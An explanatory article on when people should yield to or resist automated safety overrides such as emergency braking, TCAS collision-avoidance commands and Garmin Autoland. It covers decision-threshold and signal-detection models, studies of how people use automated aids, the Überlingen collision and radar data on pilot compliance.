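# Human deference to automated safety overrides

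## What an automated safety override is and how people can respond to one

An automated safety override is a machine's action or command, meant to prevent harm, that counters, limits or replaces what its operator is doing. Automatic braking has made overrides an ordinary part of driving, and airline pilots have worked with them for decades. The operator can yield, by letting the intervention stand or carrying out the command, or resist, by countering, cancelling or ignoring it, and either response can be a mistake.

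In a typical case, a driver is on a fast road on a sunny day, with cruise control on and only shadows ahead, when the car brakes hard. The driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds up again. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Teslas sent so many complaints of this kind to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it opened an investigation in February 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The agency identified no collisions and did not ask Tesla to take any action, but it said that closing the investigation was not a finding that the cars had no defects.

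The Tesla case is a borderline override because the braking came from the cruise control and related driving features, which the driver had switched on. NHTSA kept it separate from automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road whether or not the driver has asked for help. European Union law defines emergency braking as a system that detects a potential collision by itself and brakes to avoid or soften it. Such a system fully fits the definition of an override, and it too can brake on an empty road. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks and counts 347 reports that may involve such false braking. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The manufacturer says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce the truck's speed by about 5 mph.

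These complaints and claims show that false interventions (overrides made when the danger they are meant to prevent is absent) happen and can hurt people, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all interventions are false. Drivers don't write to a regulator when the brakes come on for a real obstacle. In the Tesla case, complaints also came in alongside recalls and press stories, which suggests that the number of complaints reflected publicity as well as problems with the brakes.

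### Four kinds of override

Overrides differ most in what the person can still do. Some issue a command, some apply a force, some set a limit, and some take over completely.

The best-known command comes from TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft, projects the flight paths forward and, if a collision looks imminent, issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or level off. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains, the software calculates how much vertical distance a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave between the aircraft. It chooses the direction that leaves more, then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still leaves enough.

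"Advisory" is a misleading word for the result. The British rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an RA immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even when air traffic control has told them to do something else, and they must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Physically, though, nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls. (On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the RA itself, so the boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp.)

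Steering assistance uses a motor to turn the wheel, and the driver can feel the wheel turning and push back. For emergency steering systems, the rules of the UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, cap the force needed to override the system at 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

Envelope protection limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do. In an aircraft with electronic flight controls, the pilot's stick sends a signal to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. The software follows the pilot's commands as long as they keep the aircraft within set bounds of speed, angle and load. In normal operation, the pilot cannot take the aircraft past those bounds, however hard they pull on the stick.

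Emergency landing systems take full control of an aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, fitted to some small aircraft, starts when someone presses a button or when the aircraft senses a loss of cabin pressure or a lack of pilot input. Pulse Kenya's *For the first time a plane landed itself after midflight emergency* (2025) describes how the system then chooses an airport based on fuel, weather and runway lengths, and flies there. A pilot who is awake and able can cancel it and take back control. Automatic emergency braking is also a takeover, but a very short one that affects a single control.

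In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared control, in which a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that people now use "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which a human still has a role. They classify emergency braking as traded control, because the machine takes over whether or not the driver has handed over control. A steering wheel that the driver and the machine turn at the same time is shared control, but a system that only warns or suggests is not, since the person still has to decide and act alone.

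What separates all these arrangements is authority, meaning how far one party can impose its action when the other opposes it. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest formula for it:

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here u_h is the human's input, u_c is the computer's, u_s is what reaches the vehicle, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the human's share. The person has sole control at λ = 1, and the machine does at λ = 0. An RA leaves λ at 1, however strict the rule behind it. A takeover sets λ to 0 until the person cancels it. No single value describes envelope protection, because the pilot has nearly all the authority inside the limit and none beyond it. A motorised steering wheel is also hard to describe with one value, because the driver and the machine both apply force to it, and the driver's share depends partly on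 how hard the driver is willing to push. Experimenters have since measured this.

### When person and machine disagree

Suppose the machine intervenes and the person thinks it shouldn't have. The machine is right if the danger is real and its action reduces it. It can be wrong because there is no danger, or because the danger is real but the action makes things worse. The person can defer or resist whether the machine is right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

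| | The person yields | The person resists |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | The intervention prevents or reduces the harm. | The harm happens, although the machine was about to prevent it. |
| **The machine is wrong** | The intervention disrupts or does harm of its own, as when a truck stops on an open road and the vehicle behind hits it. | The person undoes a needless or harmful action, as the Tesla drivers did with the accelerator. |

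Someone who always yields will never resist the machine when it is right (the top right cell), but will yield every time it is wrong (the bottom left cell). Someone who always resists avoids the second error but makes the first whenever the machine is right. So knowing how deferential a person is isn't much use unless you also know how often the machine is right and whether the person can tell.

Drivers with the same overall deference rate can differ widely in how many mistakes they make. Suppose a car intervenes 100 times, and 90 of those interventions are right. One driver yields to all 90 and resists the 10 false ones. Another also yields 90 times, but at random. On average, this second driver yields to 81 right interventions and 9 false ones, and resists 9 right ones and 1 false one. Both drivers have a deference rate of 90%, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 18 on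 average.

The outcomes are also harder to sort than the table makes them look. On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland landed a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, in Colorado after a pressurisation problem. It was the system's first activation in service. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) notes that neither of the two pilots was incapacitated. They put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

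The loss of cabin pressure was real and the automated landing was safe, but the pilots were conscious and might well have landed just as safely by hand. Leaving the system in control still looks sensible, because after losing cabin pressure they couldn't be sure of staying alert. The safe landing doesn't prove they chose correctly, since we can't know what would have happened if they had taken back control.

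### Compliance, reliance and trust

Researchers distinguish two ways in which people depend on a warning or safety system. Compliance is acting as the system directs when it signals danger. Reliance is assuming all is well when it is silent. A pilot who climbs in response to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) is complying, and a pilot who stops looking out of the window because TCAS has been quiet is relying. Either behaviour can be a problem without the other. For example, a system that never misses a threat but raises many false alarms gives people good reason to rely on it but poor reason to comply.

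Yielding is a slightly wider idea than compliance because a person can yield without doing anything. A driver who freezes while the car brakes has yielded. A pilot who freezes during an RA has not, because the aircraft continues on its old path, which has the same effect as resisting. A startled person can therefore yield or fail to yield without having any opinion about the machine.

How often people yield to an override does not measure how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust is an attitude, while reliance, which they use broadly to mean any dependence on automation, is a behaviour. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. With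 overrides, the gap between the two can be very wide. A driver may thoroughly distrust the emergency brakes and still yield to them because the braking is over before a foot can reach the accelerator.

Lee and See call trust in a machine well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course until they ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

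The standard names for these failures come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and a researcher at the engineering firm Honeywell. They distinguished four things:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the people who operate it.
- Misuse is over-reliance, meaning that people depend on a machine more than its performance warrants. They may stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions.
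- Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley name alarms that go off falsely as a common cause.
- Abuse is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without thinking about what it will do to human performance, and leave people with whatever jobs remain.

Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to the two bad cells in the table, yielding to a machine that is wrong and resisting one that is right. The match is imperfect because Parasuraman and Riley had in mind automation that people choose to engage, while emergency braking activates on its own. A driver's disuse is more likely to mean turning the system off in advance, where the car allows it.

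Abuse doesn't fit in any cell, so it is useful as a separate category. It happens long before any disagreement and can cause both kinds of error. For example, Parasuraman and Riley explain that whoever sets an alarm's threshold may ignore how rare the danger is, and operators then get so many false alarms that they learn to ignore the alarm. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described a related problem in 1983, in her "ironies of automation". Automating a job can make people less able to step in when the automation fails.

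### Why an override is not advice

Most of this vocabulary applies just as well to a machine that makes suggestions. A doctor with a computer's diagnosis on the screen can misuse it or disuse it. But the doctor can usually also order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding, while a person facing an override has few of these options.

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), the record of a forum on autonomous systems, distinguishes two ways of managing unmanned vehicles. Under "management by consent", the machine carries out a decision only after the operator approves it. Under "management by exemption", the machine starts carrying out the decision, and the operator can step in to stop it. Advice works by consent. Emergency braking and Autoland work by exemption, while envelope protection doesn't let the operator stop it at all.

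When a system takes over instead of giving advice, its plan goes ahead if the person does nothing, so resisting means reversing something already in motion. For the Tesla drivers, that meant noticing the deceleration, checking the road and moving a foot while the car was already slowing by 10 to 20 mph. At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres every second. A sudden, unexplained slowdown like this is a form of automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, and the surprise also takes up time.

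Unlike the other overrides, an RA relies on the pilot to act, and it leaves little time. It comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are due to be closest, according to SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material. Katz and colleagues explain that the TCAS software calculates the manoeuvre for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond. If the RA comes only 15 seconds ahead, a third of that time has passed before the aircraft starts the manoeuvre. If the pilot spends another five seconds looking for the other aircraft, the manoeuvre will no longer match the one the software calculated.

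Automated overrides intervene late partly to avoid false alarms. A system that intervened much earlier would have to predict further ahead, and it would interrupt people in many situations that would have resolved on their own. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS already produces a high rate of nuisance alerts in busy airspace, and that the problem has grown with traffic. Waiting gives the system better evidence but leaves the person less time to examine it. After an RA, it generally takes recorded flight data to establish whether the manoeuvre was needed.

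Blame may also affect whether people override a machine. Joichi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, told the same forum: "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." A pilot who flies against an RA and turns out to be wrong has broken an explicit rule as well as endangered an aircraft, whereas a truck driver who does nothing during a false braking and gets hit from behind has probably broken no rule.

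## How to calculate when yielding is the right choice

Yielding is the better choice when the probability of danger is above a threshold, which depends on how much harm each mistake would do: yielding when there is no danger, or resisting when there is. The threshold can be found with a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the probability, once the machine has intervened, that the danger is real. Let Cf be the cost of yielding to a false intervention and Cr the cost of resisting a justified one, each counted as the extra harm compared with making the right choice. Someone who yields pays Cf if there is no danger, so yielding costs (1 − p)Cf on average. Someone who resists pays Cr if the danger is real, so resisting costs pCr on average. Yielding is therefore cheaper when pCr > (1 − p)Cf, which rearranges to:

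p > Cf / (Cf + Cr)

Medicine has the same rule. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with Cr and H with Cf gives the formula above.

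Two of their conditions also matter for overrides. The costs must not depend on p, or the calculation counts the same risk twice. The benefit of treatment must include only the harm that treatment prevents. If emergency braking would halve the harm of a crash, Cr is the half that braking prevents. If the machine's response might make a real danger worse, p has to mean the probability that the response will help.

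### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 situations is dangerous, and that a safety system acts in 99% of the dangerous situations and 0.1% of the safe ones. These invented numbers are easiest to follow as counts over a million situations.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **All situations** | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| **The system acts** | 990 | 999 |
| **The system acts and the operator sees a hazard** | 792 | 50 |
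| **The system acts and the operator sees no hazard** | 198 | 949 |

The system acts 1,989 times, and 990 of those interventions are justified, so p is about 50%. The system acts in only one safe situation in 1,000, but safe situations are 999 times as common as dangerous ones, so it produces about as many false interventions as justified ones.

Now suppose the operator looks and sees no hazard, which happens in 20% of dangerous situations and 95% of safe ones. That leaves 198 dangerous cases and 949 safe ones, so p falls to about 17%.

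If Cf is 1 and Cr is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the operator should yield, even though the operator is 83% sure, and probably right, that the machine is wrong. The expected loss is 0.83 from yielding and about 3.5 from resisting. If Cf rises to 10, perhaps because a truck is following close behind, the threshold becomes 33% and the operator should resist, because the expected loss from yielding rises to 8.3 while the loss from resisting stays at about 3.5.

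With the lower Cf, looking made no difference to the decision, since 50% and 17% are both above 5%. Pauker and Kassirer addressed this situation in a later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), using two thresholds. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision. In the example, even a look that takes no time can change the decision only if p beforehand is between 0.3% and 19% when Cf is 1, or between 3% and 70% when Cf is 10.

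An operator can be right to resist an override even when the machine is better at detecting danger, because a weaker detector can still add evidence. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for choosing between the two, which compares the expected losses from their misses and false alarms. In this example, the machine misses 1% of dangers and acts in 0.1% of safe situations, while the operator misses 20% of dangers and sees a hazard in 5% of safe situations. If only one of them could do the whole job, it should be the machine. But the operator is still right to resist when Cf is 10 and the road looks clear.

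### When person and machine make the same mistakes

The fall from 50% to 17% assumes that the operator and the machine err independently, so that the operator sees no hazard in 95% of false interventions, the same rate as in safe situations generally.

The errors may well not be independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle, for example, may fool both the machine and the person. Suppose the operator sees no hazard in only 30% of false interventions. The 949 safe cases in the bottom row then drop to 300, and p falls only to 40%. That is above the 33% threshold for a Cf of 10, so the right choice switches from resisting to yielding. Agreement also becomes less informative. If the operator does see a hazard, p rises to 53%, compared with 94% when the errors are independent.

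This problem is much smaller in dangerous situations. The system acts in 990 of the 1,000, so the operator's record in those 990 must be close to the record for all 1,000. The 999 false interventions, however, are a tiny share of the 999,000 safe situations and could be very unusual ones. How often operators see nothing wrong on an ordinary safe road is therefore a poor guide to how often they see nothing wrong when the machine has intervened falsely. The calculation needs the second figure, which is much harder to measure.

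### Sensitivity and criterion

So far the operator has either seen a hazard or not, but real evidence comes in degrees. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, treats the evidence as a single number that tends to be higher when danger is present. Because the evidence is noisy, some safe situations score higher than some dangerous ones. A detector therefore needs a criterion, a level above which it responds as if there were danger. Lowering the criterion catches more dangers but causes more false alarms.

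Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a detector can tell the two kinds of situation apart, wherever it sets its criterion. It is the distance between the average evidence in dangerous situations and in safe ones, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, the system has a d′ of about 5.4 and the operator about 2.5. A d′ of 5 is close to perfect, but half of the system's interventions are still false.

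Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that signal detection theory can score a person, a machine or the two together on the same scale. The theory normally requires every situation to be either signal or noise, which is a simplification when danger comes in degrees.

The best criterion depends on the costs and on how common danger is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is:

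β = ((1 − p) / p) × (Cf / Cr)

The same threshold rule applies, with p now meaning the probability of danger before the operator looks. The operator should treat the situation as dangerous if what they see is at least β times as likely in a dangerous situation as in a safe one. With Cf at 1 and Cr at 20, β is about 50 if there is no safety system. Once a system has acted, β drops to about 0.05, so the operator should yield unless what they see is more than about 20 times as likely in a safe situation as in a dangerous one. A clear view is less than five times as likely, so it isn't enough to justify overriding the system. If a system is present but stays silent, β rises to about 5,000. Justified compliance and justified reliance correspond to large shifts in β like these.

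Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to operators who work with an automatic alerting system. In the ideal arrangement that Robert Sorkin and other colleagues later described, the machine reports how strong its evidence is, and the person averages that with their own, giving each a weight in proportion to its sensitivity. If the errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is:

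d′ (combined) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (machine)²)

Two detectors, each with a d′ of 1, would reach 1.41 together. Most overrides, such as automatic brakes, either activate or don't, without reporting how strong their evidence is. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that this lowers the best possible result to about 1.3. The benefit also shrinks when one detector is much better than the other. A machine with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 can reach only about 2.06, and if the person gives the machine too little weight, the pair will do worse than the machine alone. Correlated errors reduce the benefit further.

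### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested people against this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether orange or blue dots dominated in images that had, on average, 52% of one colour and 48% of the other. On some trials, an automated aid answered first and was right 93% of the time. The experimenters told participants this figure and said they were free to disagree with the aid. In two experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

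The aid helped. Accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%, and d′ by 0.54. But simply copying the aid every time would have given 93%. Bartlett and McCarley compared the pooled results with several ways of combining the two judgements:

| Strategy | Participants' d′ compared with the strategy |
|---|---|
| Weigh both sets of evidence ideally | 1.00 lower |
| Make the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | 0.69 lower |
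| Let the better of the two decide alone | 0.29 lower |
| Defer to the aid at random, 93% of the time | 0.11 lower (not a clear difference) |
| Settle every disagreement by tossing a coin | 0.27 higher |

Participants who saw a number for the strength of the evidence did no better than those who saw only a colour, even when they earned points for correct answers.

Participants' scores came close to those of someone who defers at random 93% of the time, but their pattern of answers didn't fit that strategy. Two other explanations fitted about equally well. Participants may have shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Or each may have settled disagreements with the aid at random, deferring at their own rate, anywhere from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first explanation, partly because people also adjust their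 criterion too little in other detection tasks. The difference matters for overrides because people who shift too little still resist mostly when their own evidence is strong, while people who defer at random resist just as often when it is weak.

Later tests have mostly found the same shortfall. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it in a security setting, and Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, could not remove it by changing how the aid displayed its answer. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable and found that people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid. This is not very impressive, because the ideal response to a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal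 detection* (2021) reports the same pattern.

Individual results differ widely from the averages. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. On average they did worse than the system alone, but 46.3% of them matched or beat it. Those who trusted the system gained more from its help and seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. Expertise may matter too. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were already much better. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found that correct cues did not change people's decision efficiency, though aids did help in difficult tasks.

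*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

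The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements. By a rough calculation from the pooled figures, people ended up with the right answer in about 52% of them, so they would have done better by always switching. They switched too rarely and were poor at telling good advice from bad. Their d′, a measure of that ability, was only about 0.4, counting a switch as a hit when the AI was right and as a false alarm when it was wrong.

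All of this evidence concerns advice, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants could look at each image for as long as they liked, so it would be a mistake to apply the 34% to drivers or pilots facing an override. Drivers and pilots probably also find it difficult to judge when the machine is right, since having less time is unlikely to make that easier.

### Always follow, or judge each case?

If people are poor at deciding when to resist an override, it may be better to give them a fixed rule than to leave the decision to them. Airline pilots have a nearly fixed rule. They must follow every resolution advisory (RA) from the collision avoidance system unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

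The worked example shows why such a rule can do better than a person's judgement. When Cf is 1, an operator who always yields has an average loss of 0.5 per intervention, while one who resists whenever they see no hazard has an average loss of about 2. The second operator is using real evidence and is usually right when they resist, but their few mistakes are serious enough to outweigh the benefit.

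Judging each case works better than always yielding when false interventions do a lot of harm. With Cf at 10, always yielding gives an average loss of 5 per intervention, while resisting when no hazard is visible gives about 2.2. But this assumes that looking for a hazard takes no time. If the delay causes failure in more than about 35% of the cases where the operator yields to a justified intervention, always yielding is better again. A fixed rule can therefore be right even when the operator's evidence is good enough to change the decision, if that evidence arrives too late.

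*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) makes a related argument for letting machines act without permission. If a driver hasn't noticed that the car ahead is braking, a warning prevents a crash only if the computer recognises the danger, detects that the driver isn't responding, and gets the driver to brake in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the computer gets both right 99% of the time and drivers brake in time after 80% of warnings, the warning prevents 79% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 99%. The two would prevent the same share of crashes if drivers always braked in time when warned.

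Automatic action prevents more accidents than a warning does almost by definition, because it removes a step that can fail. But false actions are exactly as frequent as false warnings in Inagaki and Sheridan's model, and they do more harm, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this harm but don't quantify it, so their comparison can't show which policy is better overall.

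The main weakness of a fixed rule is that it depends on accurate error rates. In the example, with Cf at 1, always yielding beats always resisting as long as the system acts in fewer than about 2% of safe situations. The normal rate is 0.1%, which leaves a wide margin. But if a faulty sensor makes the system act in 10% of safe situations, p is only about 1% and the operator should resist. The machine may be unable to detect the fault, while the operator may see it easily from other instruments or through a window.

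This kind of information justifies breaking the rule. A general feeling that everything looks fine doesn't, because things too often look fine when the danger is real. With Cf at 1, the operator needs evidence at least 20 times as likely in a false intervention as in a justified one. If they notice something that accompanies half of all false interventions but only one justified intervention in 200, p drops from 50% to 1%, and resisting is clearly right. Operators may also have more information about the costs than the machine does. For example, a driver may be able to see the truck behind them when the machine has no rear-facing sensor.

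The sensible compromise is usually a rule to yield, with carefully chosen exceptions. "Follow it unless you disagree" leaves the decision to the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. An exception for a specific, visible fact, such as a failed sensor or an obstacle in the path of the manoeuvre, is much easier to apply in a few seconds.

A machine can also leave room for exceptions by resisting an action instead of blocking it. Inagaki and Sheridan compare two ways of stopping a driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a moment. "Soft protection" makes the wheel stiffer, so the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more collisions when the computer is right, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer has misread the traffic. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki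 and other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they didn't fully accept hard protection against a lane change they had chosen to make. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so they weren't reluctant because of false interventions.

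## How pilots respond to collision-avoidance commands

Pilots must follow nearly every resolution advisory (RA) from TCAS, but they often respond late or too weakly. In European radar recordings, pilots followed 38% or 55% of RAs properly, depending on the scoring method. They ignore an RA altogether much less often, and when they do, they can usually see another aircraft and prefer their own judgement.

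### From detection to command

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. From a series of replies, the software calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing and how long until they meet. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots would meet in 24 seconds from six nautical miles apart.

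The crew usually gets a traffic advisory first, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The other aircraft turns amber on the display so that the pilots can look for it and get ready, but they aren't supposed to manoeuvre yet. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory (RA) follows. A voice calls out the command, such as "Climb, climb", and the instruments mark in red the vertical speeds to avoid.

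When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that they don't send both aircraft in the same direction. If both units pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches to the other. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that both crews received an RA in only 16% of encounters over core Europe. In the rest, one aircraft had no TCAS or only one needed to act.

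*TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, allows pilots the usual five seconds to respond to a first RA but only 2.5 seconds for any later one. The standard model assumes that they then accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. An aircraft in level flight would take about three more seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the RA came 25 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft would be about 460 feet higher by then. Each additional five seconds of delay would reduce that gain by 125 feet.

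The exceptions to following an RA are narrow. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over an RA, and TCAS gives no RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Pilots flying at maximum altitude should still follow a Climb RA, because they can usually trade some speed for height. Pilots should also follow an RA when air traffic control gives a contrary instruction or when they can see the other aircraft.

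### Überlingen

The RA's priority over the controller wasn't always so clear. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev had 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing had two pilots. A controller working alone in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

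The Boeing's crew followed their resolution advisory (RA). The Tupolev's crew had already started descending, and they continued when the controller, who didn't know about the RAs, repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

German investigators concluded that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew weren't simply breaking a rule. EUROCONTROL's *Follow the RA!* (2002), a safety bulletin from the same month as the collision, describes an earlier case of the same mistake, in which a Boeing 737 crew received a Climb RA but kept following a controller's instruction to descend. If they had climbed, the two aircraft would have passed 600 feet apart vertically.

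The collision happened about 1,100 feet below both aircraft's starting altitude. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both orders and stayed level, the Boeing's descent would probably have prevented the collision. Manoeuvring opposite to a command is worse than doing nothing because it cancels the manoeuvre of the crew who are obeying theirs. The threshold formula for yielding can count this harm against resisting, but a pilot has no good way to estimate it in five seconds.

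After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated explicitly that an RA takes priority over a controller's instructions and that pilots must not manoeuvre opposite to it. Version 7.0 of the TCAS software could reverse an RA that wasn't working, but not if the two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other, as the Überlingen aircraft were. To fix this, version 7.1 detects when one aircraft isn't complying and reverses the command to the other, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

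Some crews still follow a controller's instruction that contradicts a TCAS resolution advisory (RA). SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* includes a case from June 2011, when a controller's error put an Airbus and a small business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The business jet's crew, both managers at their company, received a Climb RA but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Investigators could not explain why such an experienced crew had descended.

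### What the radar recordings show

Transponders report resolution advisories (RAs) to radar stations on the ground, so analysts can count them without relying on pilot reports. Michalski and Drozdowski used twelve months of recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, their shorter account of the first results, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) report about one RA every 6,600 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

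The later report covers 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. For 144 of them, the radar messages didn't contain the speed limit that the pilot had to respect, so Michalski and Drozdowski could score only the other 1,032. They scored these in two ways.

Method A follows *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, which IATA, the airlines' trade association, wrote with EUROCONTROL. It uses only the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment after the RA. For a Climb RA, EUROCONTROL's slides *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) classify a climb of 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute as following, a slower climb as too weak, and any descent as opposite.

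Method B measures how the vertical speed has changed since the RA. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, assumes the standard acceleration after that, and tolerates errors of up to 300 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski added it after experts who had seen the first results objected that some aircraft could not have reached the required vertical speed in time.

| Response to first RA | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
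|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| **Too weak** | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| **No response** | no such category | no such category | 9% | 6% |
| **Opposite** | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| **Excessive** | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods disagree most about opposite responses. About 90% of the opposite responses that Method A counted at eight seconds were to Level Off resolution advisories (RAs), which tell a pilot to stop climbing or descending. The aircraft in these cases was typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when the RA came. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who waited the permitted five seconds and then slowed the climb at the standard rate would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the RA. Method A can therefore count a pilot's response as opposite even when the pilot is following the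 standard.

Drozdowski and Michalski note that the radar may receive the RA up to three seconds late, so some pilots had 11 seconds rather than eight. But the radar software lags in tracking vertical speed, which makes a prompt pilot look slower. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the recordings which is larger in a given case.

People have often misread the 34% as meaning that a third of pilots went the wrong way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), told members that 34% of RAs had led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reported a similar figure. Both used the first edition, which had only Method A.

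Method B, by contrast, can make a dangerous response look mild. If an aircraft is descending and its crew ignore a Climb RA, this counts as an opposite response under Method A but as no response under Method B, although the danger to the other aircraft is the same. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, but they say that only data recorded on board could show which method is better. Airlines have such data but rarely publish it. IATA planned to add Method B in 2025 to the dashboard it provides to participating airlines.

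Under Method A, waiting until 12 seconds to assess the response raises the share of resolution advisories (RAs) followed, but almost entirely for Level Off RAs, where it rises from 43% to 63%. For Climb and Descend RAs, it rises only from 24% to 26%. The samples differ slightly because some RAs had ended by then. Under Method B, the overall share doesn't improve. Much of the apparent improvement under Method A probably comes from aircraft finishing manoeuvres that their pilots had begun in time.

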